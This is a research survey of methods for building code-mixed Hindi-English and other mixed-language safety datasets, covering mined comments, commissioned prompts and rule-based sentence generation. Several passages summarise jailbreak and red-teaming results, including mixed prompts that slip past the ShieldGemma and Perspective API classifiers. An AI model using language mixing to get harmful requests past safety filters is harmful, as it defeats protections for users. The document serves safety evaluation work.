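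The published figures allow a rough upper estimate for India. Zhao and colleagues list nine locations by share of users' IP addresses. India isn't among them, and the smallest share listed is Canada's, at 1.89%. If India's share was lower than that, and its users were as active as everyone else, they produced fewer than 50,000 of the 2.64 million turns. At WildChat's overall rates, the moderation classifier would have flagged no more than about 350 of their messages for something other than sexual content. That count includes messages in plain English, so the number of harmful mixed requests is probably much smaller. Speakers of Indian languages in other countries would add some, and the classifier may have missed others.

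An actual count would require a search. *WildVis* (2024) presents a tool for searching WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which a researcher could use to look for romanized Hindi words such as "kaise" ("how") and "nahi" ("not") before reading the results. This would give a minimum, because it would miss other spellings. Reading a large random sample would help set a maximum. The sample would need to be large because, even if 1,000 messages contained no mixed requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or nearly 8,000 turns. Even a complete count would not show how common mixing is among chatbot users generally. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) cautions that WildChat may not represent real use across languages, since its users opted in to get free access.

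Researchers can also recruit people to chat. For *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), two groups, of 24 and 18 participants, each had two conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about culture. Depending on the group and topic, between 28% and 67% of participants switched languages at least once. The study produced 479 user messages, enough for a small style sample but not for a safety dataset.

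### Making use of comments

With so few real requests available, teams can use mined comments in two ways. One is to write new requests that copy the comments' spellings, density of mixing and kinds of words that switch. COMI-LINGUA is suitable only for this, because its creators removed hate speech and abuse, but it does show habits that a writer might overlook. In one example from Sheth and colleagues, the English words "office" and "traffic" are in Devanagari, while the Hindi words "kal" ("tomorrow") and "hai" are in Latin letters. With this approach, somebody still has to write and label every request.

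Alternatively, a team can rewrite the comments as requests. Adding "kyun" ("why") to "Is phone ki battery jaldi khatam hoti hai" ("This phone's battery runs out quickly") turns it into a question, and other product reviews can supply harmless prompts in the same way. This keeps much of the original wording, but the rewriter may tidy the spelling without meaning to, and each rewritten item needs a new label because the old one applied to a different text. An abusive comment can become a request to write abuse, but it won't help with categories such as fraud or weapons.

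Large unlabelled collections can also familiarise a model with mixed text before it learns a particular task, though this does not teach it what to refuse. Nayak and Joshi trained BERT, an older language model, on their tweets, and its score on romanized sentiment analysis rose from 59.2 to 63.7. Mazumder and Anil consider this approach stronger than fine-tuning alone where such a corpus exists.

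### How the source and the search affect the data

Searching by keyword changes how much abuse a dataset contains. Raihan and colleagues used offensive terms to select the 5,000 Facebook comments in TB-OLID, and 47.6% were offensive. Chakravarthi and colleagues, who describe no such search, found 23.5% in Tamil, 19.0% in Kannada and 3.5% in Malayalam. The platforms and languages differ too, but the keywords probably explain much of the gap, so TB-OLID can't be used to estimate how common abuse is on Facebook.

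The keywords also affect which abuse the search finds. Raihan and colleagues took theirs from a list of 175 terms in Bangla script and converted them to Latin letters with a program. Bangla speakers spell romanized words in many ways, so the search probably favoured comments that matched the program's spelling. A keyword search will also miss insults that rely on sarcasm or shared knowledge, like the Tamil comment about dislikes. A classifier trained on the results could score well by memorising the word list.

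Platform style is harder to correct. The trailer comments average 8 to 11 words, compared with 23.6 for the prompts in *BanglaShield*, so they provide little evidence of how people mix languages in longer explanations. Script can also vary with platform. *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali* (2022) notes that most Bengali hate-speech datasets at the time came from Facebook pages and used Bengali script. Comparing one of those datasets with a set of romanized tweets would not show whether a difference came from the script or the platform.

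Language identification adds errors in both directions. Chakravarthi and colleagues used software to remove comments in other languages, but annotators still marked 24.4% of the Kannada set as not Kannada, compared with 8.0% for Malayalam and 4.1% for Tamil. That left 5,874 Kannada comments, of which 1,477 were offensive. The software may also have removed romanized Kannada that it misidentified as another language, and the published counts don't include those losses.

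A filter that favours comments with a lot of English could also make a test easier. In TB-OLID's mixed comments, 38% of the words were English, and most of the better models that Raihan and colleagues tested in 2023 did slightly better on these comments than on purely romanized ones. HateBERT, a model trained on abusive English, scored 0.74 on the mixed comments and 0.69 on the purely romanized ones.

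### Privacy, consent and access

WildChat's users agreed to publication, but the papers on L3Cube-HingCorpus and TB-OLID describe scraping tools and do not mention asking the people who wrote the posts for permission. Nayak and Joshi removed user mentions, and Chakravarthi and colleagues removed all user-related information. Raihan and colleagues describe no such step, although 1,192 of the comments in their dataset target an individual, sometimes by name. These individuals may have had no part in the conversation, and publishing the dataset spreads the insults further.

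Removing usernames does not always hide who wrote a post, because someone who searches for its exact wording may find the author. Zhao and colleagues used automated tools to remove names, phone numbers and other details from WildChat, but they acknowledge that the encoded IP addresses and browser information they released could let researchers link conversations from one user. Linked conversations may together identify someone even if no single one does.

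Using mined text only as a style reference reduces these risks, since a team can publish spelling lists and mixing statistics while keeping the posts private. Rewritten comments offer less protection because they may retain distinctive phrases and personal details. In either case, a team repeating one of these collections needs to check the platform's current terms and applicable law. A scraper that worked in 2019 or 2022 may not work now, and using it may not be allowed.

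## Having native speakers write the prompts

Paying people to write prompts avoids many of the consent problems of mining, because the writers know what the text is for and can agree to its release. It also produces requests instead of comments. Writers can be given a topic or category of harm, a seed prompt to put in their own words, or a machine-made draft to correct, and the starting material affects what they write.

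| The writer receives | The writer might hand in |
|---|---|
| The topic "losing a bank card" | bhai card gum ho gya, koi paise to nai nikal lega? ("Brother, I've lost my card, could someone take money out?") |
| The seed prompt "How do I block a lost debit card?", to type as if to a friend | debit card kho gya yaar, block kaise kru |
| The draft "Main apne khoye hue debit card ko kaise block karun?" | Apna khoya hua debit card kaise block karu? |

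A native speaker who is given a seed prompt keeps its question but chooses the words and spelling. If given only a topic, the writer asks a different question. Correcting a translated draft instead produces a prompt that is grammatical but still sounds like a translation.

### What each kind of commission produces

Free writing probably gives the most natural text, since writers have no existing sentence to follow. It is also the best way to find harms that outsiders overlook. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, searched 12 English safety datasets for 20 terms connected with harms in Bangladesh, such as "yaba" (methamphetamine pills) and "bKash" (a mobile payment service that fraudsters target). They found a single match, for "dowry", in 80,587 prompts. A team that takes its seed prompts from those datasets will miss such harms, however good its writers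 are.

The drawback is that a freely written prompt has no English version to compare it with. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *SEA-SafeguardBench* by having native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries propose 1,338 local topics, then write safe and unsafe prompts about them in both English and their own language. The task didn't call for mixed text, but the same procedure would work for it. It also produces harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones.

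When writers rewrite a seed prompt, the request and its label stay the same, so this method suits making paired versions of the same prompt. But the rewrites can't cover a wider range of requests than the seed set, and an English seed may influence the writer's word choice. Someone who would normally ask how to get a card "band" (shut off) may copy "block" from the seed.

Translating existing prompts gives native speakers the least freedom in what they write. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail, a dataset of harmful requests in ten languages, from 315 English prompts. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which came from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine other languages, with instructions to preserve the meaning.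 A separate group of native speakers checked a random subset, with a target pass rate above 97%. The versions match closely, but each is in one language, and the instruction to preserve meaning gave translators no reason to write casually.

Later work has used MultiJail's Bangla prompts to build mixed data. *BanglaShield* converts them, among other prompts, into three written forms. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) also draws on them, but it uses fixed rules that replace only nouns with English, so no bilingual writer chose where those sentences switch languages.

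Correcting machine drafts is the quickest method and keeps different writers' versions similar. Tasawong and colleagues used it for 600 items from English safety datasets. In preliminary trials, annotators who translated from scratch all produced different sentences, while those who started from Google's translation and strictly followed the guidelines produced nearly identical ones. This consistency helps when comparing languages, but it is a drawback for training data, which should contain the variety that correction removes.

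Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine-drafted mixed prompts for *TukaBench*, a safety benchmark for African languages. Fluent bilinguals first wrote three examples per language, each with an English prompt, its full translation and a natural mixed version. A language model imitated these to draft mixed versions of 343 prompts, and native speakers corrected every draft. The mixed and unmixed sets contain the same requests, so their results could be compared directly. Mixing led to fewer off-target answers, while attack success rose for some models and languages and fell for others. The drafts for each language still depend on sentences from at most three people, and correctors may leave a switch that is acceptable but that they would never have made themselves.

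The methods can also be used in sequence. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers corrected the machine-translated opening of a conversation and then wrote the later turns, adapting to the model's replies. The openings are comparable across languages, but the later turns are less so.

### How much writers mix without a target

*Going PLACES* is the largest of these commissions and shows what happens when writers can choose their language. Its prompts are for image generation, so most describe scenes rather than ask the questions a chatbot receives.

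The researchers contracted four universities, in Mangalore (Karnataka, India), Phagwara (Punjab, India), Kano (Nigeria) and Cape Coast (Ghana). They avoided the largest Indian cities. Each university could recruit up to 200 adult students and 15 faculty supervisors to produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. The students attended online workshops on AI safety, then campus events where they tried out ideas based on local symbols and customs. Supervisors gave daily feedback and checked the submissions, and the researchers reviewed incoming prompts with them weekly.

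A student typed a prompt, looked at 12 images from several models, and submitted any that seemed harmful, along with an explanation. Their training steered students towards prompts whose text looked innocent. The team didn't specify how much to mix languages, but its feedback encouraged students to use the language they preferred in conversation.

About 20% of the prompts mixed languages, compared with 42.2% in Adversarial Nibbler, the earlier online challenge, even though an estimated 57% of that challenge's participants were in North America. This is strange if both figures measure everyday mixing. The researchers identified languages with software, and their analysis discusses Japanese and Indonesian among the main languages of the prompts, even after they had removed languages that people in the four regions were unlikely to speak. The software may also have counted names of dishes, artists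 and places as foreign words. The 20% is therefore a rough figure, and comparing it with Adversarial Nibbler shows little about who mixes languages more.

The published examples also have an English frame, unlike the Hindi-framed questions in earlier sections. "Generate an image of a man holding igiya", for instance, is an English sentence with one Hausa noun, the word for "rope". *Going PLACES* acknowledges that using English for the workshops and instructions may have encouraged this. A safety team that needs requests with a Hindi or Hausa frame would have to give its instructions in that language.

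### Two classifiers on the mixed prompts

The researchers also tested whether mixing hides harmful text from safety classifiers. They translated the non-English parts of each mixed prompt into English with Google Translate, then ran both versions through ShieldGemma, which checks for harmful requests, and Perspective API, which scores toxicity.

| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
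| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma classified 2.13% of the prompts as unsafe in English but safe when mixed, and Perspective API did the same for 5.27%. *Going PLACES* notes that these are about 39% and 25% of the prompts each classifier flagged in English, and concludes that mixed prompts can get around safety filters.

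Neither ShieldGemma nor Perspective API was much less likely to flag the code-mixed prompts than the English versions. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the English versions and 4.90% of the mixed ones, while Perspective API flagged 20.93% and 20.63%. If the test covered all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts, the net loss was about 23 prompts for ShieldGemma and 12 for Perspective API. The classifiers were inconsistent on individual prompts, flagging some only in English and nearly as many only in mixed form.

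The test also can't show which verdict was right, because it has no human labels for whether the text itself was harmful, and the students were trying to write innocent-looking text. For example, one classifier rated the mixed "igiya" prompt unsafe, but rated it safe once "rope" replaced the Hausa word. That is a false alarm, and counting it as a successful detection would make the mixed results look better than they are.

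### Writing one case in several registers

Islam and colleagues deliberately varied the writing style. Their dataset, BanglaSafe, has 879 prompts in 17 categories of harm, each tied to a Bangladeshi law or a documented source. One native Bangla speaker wrote 309 of the prompts, working from newspapers' court and cybercrime reporting, charities' case files, human-rights records and financial intelligence reports. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line.

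The prompts come in five styles. Two are in English: a direct request and a request from a supposed researcher. The other three are in Bangla: formal journalism, official case-file language, and a casual message that mixes in English, which the paper calls Banglish. The machine-generated set covers 114 cases in all five styles, so it accounts for 114 of the 190 casual prompts, and the human writer wrote the other 76.

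The casual prompts are mostly in Bengali script. The median share of Latin letters is 7.9% in casual prompts and 18.1% in official-style ones, where writers use English technical terms. This measure doesn't count English words written in Bengali script, which may be more common in casual messages. Even so, a team that looks for code-mixing only in casual text will overlook the official style, which uses plenty of English.

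Across 18 models, the casual mixed prompts had the lowest attack success rate, 45.8%, and the journalistic ones the highest, 63.3%, counting partly harmful answers as successes. But the casual prompts also presented the request as a plea for help from a friend or in an emergency, while the journalistic ones asked for something like a news report, so the difference doesn't show that mixing makes models safer. To measure the effect of mixing, a team has to keep the scenario the same and change only the language.

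Attack success was also lower on the human-written prompts (47.6%) than on the generated ones (56.9%). Both sets have a similar mix of styles, so the mix explains very little of the gap. But the sets contain different cases, which may also differ in difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed to authorship alone. A later section covers the separate question of whether human or machine translation affects attack success.

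### Instructions and choice of writers

Writers should not receive a target for mixing. The specification describes the finished dataset, and a team can meet it by recruiting suitable people and selecting from what they write. If each writer has to include two English words per sentence, the team will learn only that people can follow instructions. A brief for rewriting might read:

> You want to ask a chatbot this question. Type it on your phone the way you normally would. Use any language or mixture of languages, any script and any spelling. If you would ask it in one language, do that.

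If the data is for testing chatbots, the instructions to writers should probably say "chatbot" rather than "friend", since people may use fewer jokes and abbreviations with a machine. Editors should also accept any spelling, because changing every "kru" to "karu" removes the variation that the team paid for. Typing on a phone also lets writers use their usual keyboard and autocorrect.

Examples should be chosen carefully because people copy them. After the workshops for *Going PLACES*, the team had to discourage repetitive prompts about red paint and other blood-like liquids, which resembled examples from the training. Akinode and colleagues didn't let the people writing their new prompts see JailbreakBench, a well-known English set, so that they wouldn't imitate its style. If a brief needs examples, they should vary in how heavily they mix languages, and one should have no mixing.

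Who writes the prompts matters as much as the brief. The participants in *Going PLACES* were all students, who are younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. BanglaSafe's human-written prompts reflect one person's habits. For the bank's chatbot, a team would want customers of different ages from several Hindi-speaking regions, including people who seldom write in English. It should record each writer's region, age group and languages, and limit how much any one person contributes. Much of the Adversarial Nibbler data that had no counterpart in *Going PLACES* came from a single participant. Putting all of a writer's prompts in either the training set or the test set also stops a model from scoring higher because it has learned that writer's style.

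### Pay, distress and second readers

Akinode and colleagues paid $0.40 for each mixed prompt and $0.50 for each translated one, rates they had agreed with the annotators. A rate of $0.40 comes to $12 an hour if each prompt takes two minutes but $4 if it takes six, so a team needs to time a pilot before setting a rate. The universities in *Going PLACES* received enough for an average of $120 to $150 per person. In Punjab, where 120 students submitted 5,286 distinct prompts, that would be about $3 a prompt, though the students also had to examine images and explain the harm. Paying per prompt rewards speed, which may lead to short and repetitive writing.

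The work can also be upsetting. Akinode and colleagues warned annotators in advance, showed them the hardest material, asked them to confirm before starting, and stayed reachable throughout. Students in *Going PLACES* could leave at any time and were advised, for example, to work in short sessions and take breaks. The Punjab programme also paid for a counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service. Images may be more distressing than text, but such high use suggests that a list of helplines is not enough. A right to stop is also more useful if the team pays for work already done and lets people decline whole categories of harm.

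People outside the project need protection too. More than half of BanglaSafe's prompts refer to a specific incident, and some name people who appeared in public reports. Writers can often keep what happened but change the names, so that victims and their families aren't named again.

Every prompt needs a second reader to confirm that the request makes sense and the label is right. This reader may question the wording but should not rewrite it to suit personal taste. In a check of 143 generated prompts for BanglaSafe, two native speakers agreed on harm for 95.1% but on cultural authenticity for only 51.7%. Most of their disagreements concerned prompts containing English, although the instructions said to accept standard mixing as authentic. If either reader had been free to "correct" the prompts, they could have removed much ordinary mixing.

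The writer also shouldn't be the only judge of whether an attack worked, because someone who has spent ten turns trying to get a harmful answer may be too ready to see one. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, the translators who wrote the conversations also decided whether the result was harmful.

### Whether writers exaggerate the mixing

People who know that a researcher wants mixed prompts may mix more than they usually do. This seems likely when the task requires mixing, as with the students who wrote three-language posts for OffMix-3L. People may also mix less than usual. A student whose lecturer reads every submission may write more carefully than in private, and may use either more English or less. We can't tell from the 20% in *Going PLACES* whether either effect occurred, because there is no record of how often the same students mix in their own messages.

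An organisation with real messages and permission to use them could test this by turning, say, 200 harmless customer questions into short scenarios, such as "You have lost your bank card and want to stop anyone using it." Other customers would then type the question they would ask in each scenario. Because both sets of questions would cover the same topics, the team could compare their share of mixed messages, spread of CMI and number of switch points. If 40% of the original questions were mixed but 70% of the commissioned ones were, the task probably increased mixing. The team could also give half the writers the scenarios in Hindi and half in English to measure how much of the increase came from the English wording.

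Researchers could control for differences between writers by comparing how often each person switches languages in commissioned prompts and in their own messages. Volunteers could run a program on their phones that counts the switches in recent messages and reports only the totals, so that researchers never read the text. However, people write to friends about different things, and perhaps in a different style. Conversations with a chatbot, like those in *Beyond Bilingual*, are closer in purpose to the prompts, but the participants still know that they are in a study.

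Both tests would have to use harmless questions, since nobody has a good sample of spontaneous harmful ones. Applying the results to harmful prompts assumes that people mix languages in much the same way when they ask for something dangerous, and they may not if they are nervous or trying to avoid a filter. If the tests show that writers exaggerate the mixing, a team can choose prompts with as much mixing as the real messages. That would correct the amount of mixing, but not any switches that writers put in unnatural places.

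## Generating mixed sentences with word substitution and grammatical rules

Software can build mixed sentences without a bilingual writer choosing each switch. The methods that came before large language models combine words from a sentence and its translation. The simplest replaces words in one with the aligned words from the other, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as a baseline that needs few resources to produce mixed text in bulk. Other methods add rules from linguistics about where bilinguals switch languages.

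A three-word sentence shows how the methods differ. "I bought milk" is "maine doodh kharida" in Hindi or, word for word, "I milk bought". ("Maine" is "main", meaning "I", with the ending "ne", which Hindi adds to the subject of many past-tense verbs.) An alignment is a set of links between corresponding words, here I–maine, bought–kharida and milk–doodh. Written as word positions, with English first, these links are (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Two links cross when their words come in opposite orders in the two languages. The links for "bought" and "milk" cross because English puts the verb before its object and Hindi puts it after.

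### Translating, aligning and substituting

The basic recipe has four steps.

1. Translate the sentence, unless a translation already exists.
2. Link the words with an alignment program, which learns from many sentence pairs which words tend to appear together.
3. Choose one of the two sentences as the base and decide how many of its words to replace.
4. Put in the linked words from the other language, keeping the base sentence's word order.

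Raheem and Elrashid (2022), in *Domain Curricula for Code-Switched MT at MixMT 2022*, used this recipe to make Hindi-English data for training a translation system. They replaced a random 15% of the words in each Hindi sentence with English. In sentences of fewer than seven words they replaced one, so the milk sentence would have three equally likely results:

- maine milk kharida
- I doodh kharida
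- maine doodh bought

Only "maine milk kharida" is ordinary Hinglish. "I doodh kharida" lacks the "ne" that "kharida" requires, and "maine doodh bought" ends a Hindi sentence with an English past-tense verb, which Hindi speakers rarely do. A team could avoid both problems by replacing only nouns, but it would miss the verbs and longer phrases that people also switch.

Hamed, Habash and Vu (2023), in *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts*, replaced 19% of the words in Egyptian Arabic sentences with English ones, to match the 18.8% share of English words in mixed sentences from recorded interviews. But the English share varied between the real sentences with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points, and a single replacement rate can't reproduce that variation.

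Some versions don't use a word aligner. A program can instead look up each word in a bilingual dictionary, though it may pick the wrong sense. Jawahar, Nagoudi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Text-to-Text Transformers for English to Hinglish Machine Translation with Synthetic Code-Mixing*, trained a model to place English and Hindi words with similar meanings close together. Their program ranks the words in an English sentence by how closely each matches a Hindi word, then replaces them in that order. This favours words with close Hindi matches, which may not be the words that speakers switch.

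### The Equivalence Constraint

In 1980 the linguist Shana Poplack proposed that speakers switch languages only at points where the word order of both agrees. *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching* (Bhat, Choudhury and Bali, 2016) and *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* (Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues, 2018) turned this rule into a program. The program works on parse trees, which divide a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words.

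1. Parse the English sentence. "I bought milk" has a subject, "I", and a verb phrase, "bought milk", which contains a verb and an object.
2. Build a matching Hindi tree by putting in the aligned words and reordering the parts of each phrase. The verb phrase becomes "doodh kharida".
3. Choose the English or Hindi word for each place in the tree, finishing one phrase before starting the next. Reject any run of words in one language that does not occur in that language's original sentence, such as "I milk".
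4. Reject the sentence if any word or phrase stands in a position that its own language would not give it.
5. At each switch, check that the parts of the phrase before that point are the same in both languages, so that one switch does not force another later on.

Both languages put the subject before the verb phrase, so a speaker can switch languages after the subject. Word order inside the verb phrase differs, so the speaker cannot switch there. The only mixed sentences that pass are "maine bought milk" and "I doodh kharida". "Maine milk kharida" fails at step 4 because English would not put "milk" before the verb.

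Parsers can be too inaccurate for this procedure when the two languages differ greatly. *Code-Switched Language Models Using Neural Based Synthetic Data from Parallel Sentences* (Winata, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) therefore leaves out the trees for English and Mandarin and allows substitution only where links do not cross. In the milk sentence, only the I–maine link crosses no other link, so this shortcut gives the same two results.

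### The Matrix Language Frame

*The Decades Progress on Code-Switching Research in NLP* (2022) summarizes Carol Myers-Scotton's theory from the 1990s, in which the matrix language governs word order and most or all of the grammatical elements, while the embedded language can supply elements with little or no grammatical function. Bhat and colleagues programmed a related version that Aravind Joshi published in 1985.

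1. Choose the matrix language and start from its sentence and parse tree.
2. Mark the words and phrases that the program may replace. Pronouns, prepositions and other function words can't switch by themselves, and neither can auxiliary verbs or verbs that carry tense.
3. Replace one or more of the marked phrases with the corresponding phrase in the embedded language.
4. Keep the matrix language's order everywhere else, and don't switch back inside an inserted phrase.

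With Hindi as the matrix language, "maine" must stay because it is a pronoun, and "kharida" must stay because it carries the tense. The program can replace only "doodh", producing "maine milk kharida". With English as the matrix language, the only result is "I bought doodh". A looser program might insert the whole phrase "bought milk" after "maine", since the theory lets function words enter as part of a larger phrase. The Hindi sentence would then have an English tense, which the rule about verbs is meant to prevent.

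### The disagreement over "maine milk kharida"

| Candidate | Word substitution | Strict Equivalence Constraint | Relaxed Equivalence Constraint | Matrix Language Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maine milk kharida | From the Hindi sentence | No | Yes | Yes, Hindi frame |
| I bought doodh | From the English sentence | No | Yes | Yes, English frame |
| maine bought milk | From the English sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
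| I doodh kharida | From the Hindi sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| maine doodh bought | From the Hindi sentence | No | No | No |

No sentence here satisfies the strict forms of both theories. Supporters of the Equivalence Constraint explain "maine milk kharida" by treating "milk" as a Hindi borrowing, in which case the sentence contains no switch. Bhat and colleagues call this explanation debatable. Their relaxed version of the constraint allows the sentence because it exempts nouns, adjectives and similar content words from the order check.

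Hindi-English speakers switch nouns more than other words, so a program that followed the strict constraint would leave out the most common kind of Hinglish. It would also produce sentences such as "maine bought milk", in which only a pronoun has changed. The Matrix Language Frame or the relaxed constraint is a better choice for Hindi-English data.

The theories also differ on longer phrases. Bhat and colleagues start from "Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se" ("Saturday is boring from that perspective"), where the Hindi postposition "se" ("from") follows its noun. The Matrix Language Frame allows "that perspective se" because a whole English noun phrase is inserted into the Hindi sentence. The Equivalence Constraint rules it out because in English the noun phrase would follow "from". The Equivalence Constraint does allow "that nazariye se", which the Matrix Language Frame rules out because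 "that" is a function word switched on its own.

### English verbs with a Hindi light verb

When speakers put an English verb into a Hindi sentence, they usually add "karna" ("to do"), which carries the tense and agreement. Linguists call this a light verb because it adds little meaning of its own. With the English verb, the milk sentence would be "maine doodh buy kiya", literally "I milk buy did". Jawahar and colleagues reproduce a Hinglish sentence that uses the same structure in "teach karna" ("to teach").

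A method that only picks words from "I bought milk" and "maine doodh kharida" can't produce "maine doodh buy kiya", because neither sentence contains "buy" or "kiya". Plain substitution could only insert "bought". A team would need an extra rule that replaces the Hindi verb with the base form of the English one and adds the right form of "karna". That form depends on the object's gender as well as the tense. "Kitaab" ("book") is feminine, so "maine kitaab kharidi" ("I bought a book") would become "maine kitaab buy ki".

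Hindi already has many verbs of this type, and substitution can work well on them. Bhat and colleagues' test sentences include "samay barbaad karte hain" ("waste time"), where "barbaad" carries the meaning and "karte hain" the grammar. Replacing "barbaad" gives "samay waste karte hain", which is natural. But if the aligner links "waste" to all three words of the Hindi verb, the result is "samay waste", with no Hindi verb left. Given the same links, the program of Pratapa and colleagues would produce "waste" or "barbaad karte hain" but never "waste karte hain", because it treats several words linked to one foreign word as a single unit.

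A rule for light verbs also needs a list of the English verbs that people combine with them. Many speakers who would write "order kiya" might still prefer "kharida" to "buy kiya", so the list should come from messages by the intended users.

### The GCM toolkit

GCM is a program from Microsoft Research India that implements both theories. Rizvi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *GCM*, describe how it works. A user supplies sentence pairs, or sentences in one language along with a translation system. For machine-translated pairs, the program can check quality by translating the result back into the original language and calculating

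score = edit distance between the original and the back-translation / length of the longer one

A score of 0 means an exact match. Pratapa and colleagues accepted pairs that scored up to 0.7, which is lenient. If the score is computed over words, "I bought milk" could come back as "I sold water" and still pass, with a score of 0.67. A synonym raises the score as much as a wrong word does, so the check doesn't distinguish a harmless rewording from a change of meaning. It therefore can't replace a bilingual reader for safety data, where one wrong word can change the label.

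GCM then aligns the words in each sentence pair and parses one of the sentences. Its two parsers cover English but not Hindi, so it uses the alignment to build the Hindi tree from the English one. The released code, *CodeMixed Text Generator*, has separate scripts for alignment, preparation and generation, so a team can inspect the alignments before generating anything.

The generation stage produces every sentence that the chosen theory allows. From 100,000 English-Spanish pairs, Pratapa and colleagues generated 31 million sentences, an average of 310 per pair. GCM therefore keeps at most five per pair by default. It can choose them at random or try to match the switch-point fraction of real mixed text. It can also tag every word with its language, which avoids most of the tagging errors that affect scraped text.

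GCM generates no mixed sentences for many sentence pairs. Hamed and colleagues ran it on 309,000 Arabic-English pairs, which took about 12 hours for each theory. The Equivalence Constraint gave mixed sentences for about 142,000 pairs (46%), and the matrix-language rules for about 98,000 (32%). They had already replaced GCM's default alignments with others that produced more output, so alignment was probably part of the problem. At these rates, 1,000 seed prompts would yield mixed versions of only 460 with the Equivalence Constraint or 318 with the matrix-language rules.

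For *X-RiSAWOZ*, Moradshahi, Shen and colleagues (2023) needed a Hindi-English version of every line in a set of conversations with a task assistant, so they used word substitution when GCM returned nothing. This keeps all the items but puts two kinds of mixing in one dataset. Each item should be labeled with the method that produced it, because the sentences GCM can't handle may be longer or less literally translated, and a model could do worse on them for those reasons.

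### A Hinglish dataset built with a dictionary

Singh's September 2026 study of truthfulness used the dictionary method. Singh wanted to know whether a classifier that reads a model's internal activations could still detect wrong answers when the questions were in Hinglish. He could not get the natural mixed text he wanted from the existing collections LinCE or GLUECoS, so he built his own.

Singh started with 2,242 Hindi questions, each with a passage containing the answer. Hindi remained the matrix language, and pronouns, postpositions, conjunctions and forms of "to be" stayed as they were. The program replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations from MUSE, a bilingual dictionary. The target was to replace 40% of the content words in each passage and question, but the actual rate varied because the dictionary lacked some words. The full set of 5,674 items also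 includes the original Hindi items and 1,190 English ones.

Singh describes this as following the Matrix Language Frame, but it is looser than the version above because it lets verbs switch languages. If the dictionary listed "kharida", the program could produce "maine doodh bought".

The three models that Singh tested did about as badly in Hinglish as in Hindi. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave acceptable answers to 24.4% of the Hinglish questions and 24.2% of the Hindi ones, compared with 86.4% in English. He concludes that the gap with English comes mainly from the Hindi, not the mixing. This is reasonable for Hindi sentences with some words swapped, but it may not hold for real Hinglish, which he notes has varied spellings, irregular switch points and personal styles. His Hindi words also seem to have stayed in Devanagari, since he suggests that a shared script helped classifiers trained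 on Hindi work on Hinglish.

The scoring may also have penalized correct answers. Singh counted an answer as acceptable if enough of its words matched a reference answer, and he describes replacing words in the passages and questions but not in the references. If "doodh" was changed to "milk" in a passage but not in the reference, a model that correctly copied "milk" would get no credit for that word. Making the same substitutions in the reference answers would avoid this problem.

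### How the failures show

| Failure | Example | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alignment | "maine bought kharida" ("I bought bought") | Part of the meaning is missing, and another part may appear twice |
| Missing inflection | "maine doodh buy" | The sentence has no tense, or a word has the wrong form |
| Doubled word | "koee a unit", where "koee" already means "a" or "any" | Two neighbouring words, one from each language, mean the same thing |
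| Unlikely switch | "Will tum come tomorrow?" ("tum" is "you") | The meaning is clear, but speakers wouldn't write it |
| Unrealistic sampling | Pronouns switch as often as nouns | Single sentences may look fine, but the proportions across the dataset are wrong |

The alignment error in the table would occur if a program linked "bought" to "doodh" because both come second. Bhat and colleagues found that their programs were very sensitive to small alignment errors. They also found that translations from Google and Bing in 2016 were not literal enough, so a linguist translated and aligned 50 sentences by hand. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, but this may not solve the problem, because fluent translations are not always literal.

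Dictionaries cause most inflection errors because they list words without context. In an example from Hamed and colleagues, dictionary lookup turned "I want to try Italian food" into an Arabic sentence with "wanting" in place of the verb. Three bilingual speakers could at least guess the meaning of 65% of the sentences made with the dictionary, compared with 91% to 96% for the other methods.

Generated sentences can repeat a word in both languages, as in "koee a unit" from Raheem and Elrashid's data. This doubling can occur when a program switches between two sentences with different word orders. *Comparing Grammatical Theories of Code-Mixing* (Pratapa and Choudhury, 2021) lists the output "A superconductor levitates on a magnetic magnética". English puts "magnetic" before "track" and Spanish puts "magnética" after "pista", so a program that switches languages between those positions repeats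 the adjective and loses the noun. Doubling may also make a test easier. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) notes that text written by language models often contains synonyms in both languages, which may help a model by showing it which words correspond.

Unlikely switches are harder to find automatically because nothing in the sentence is strictly wrong. In a study by Bhat and colleagues, five Hindi-English bilinguals rated how likely people were to use "Will tum come tomorrow?" and gave it an average of 1.8 out of 5. Some also objected to "neeras" ("boring") as too formal for a mixed sentence. Translated safety prompts probably contain many such words, which will make a sentence sound odd even when the switch is correct.

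Sampling can make these problems worse. The sentences that Pratapa and colleagues generated had an average switch-point fraction of 0.35, compared with about 0.105 in real English-Spanish tweets. Sampling to match the fraction in real tweets corrects the number of switches but not which words switch. "Maine milk kharida" changes language at both of its word boundaries, while "maine bought milk" changes at one. A program selecting between them to match the low fraction in real text would select the second, even though speakers switch at the pronoun less often.

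Hamed and colleagues' results show a similar problem on a larger scale. Matching reduced the switch-point fraction under the Equivalence Constraint from 0.29 to 0.24, close to the 0.22 in real interviews. But English was the dominant language in the generated sentences, making up 64.4% of the words, compared with 22.1% in the real ones.

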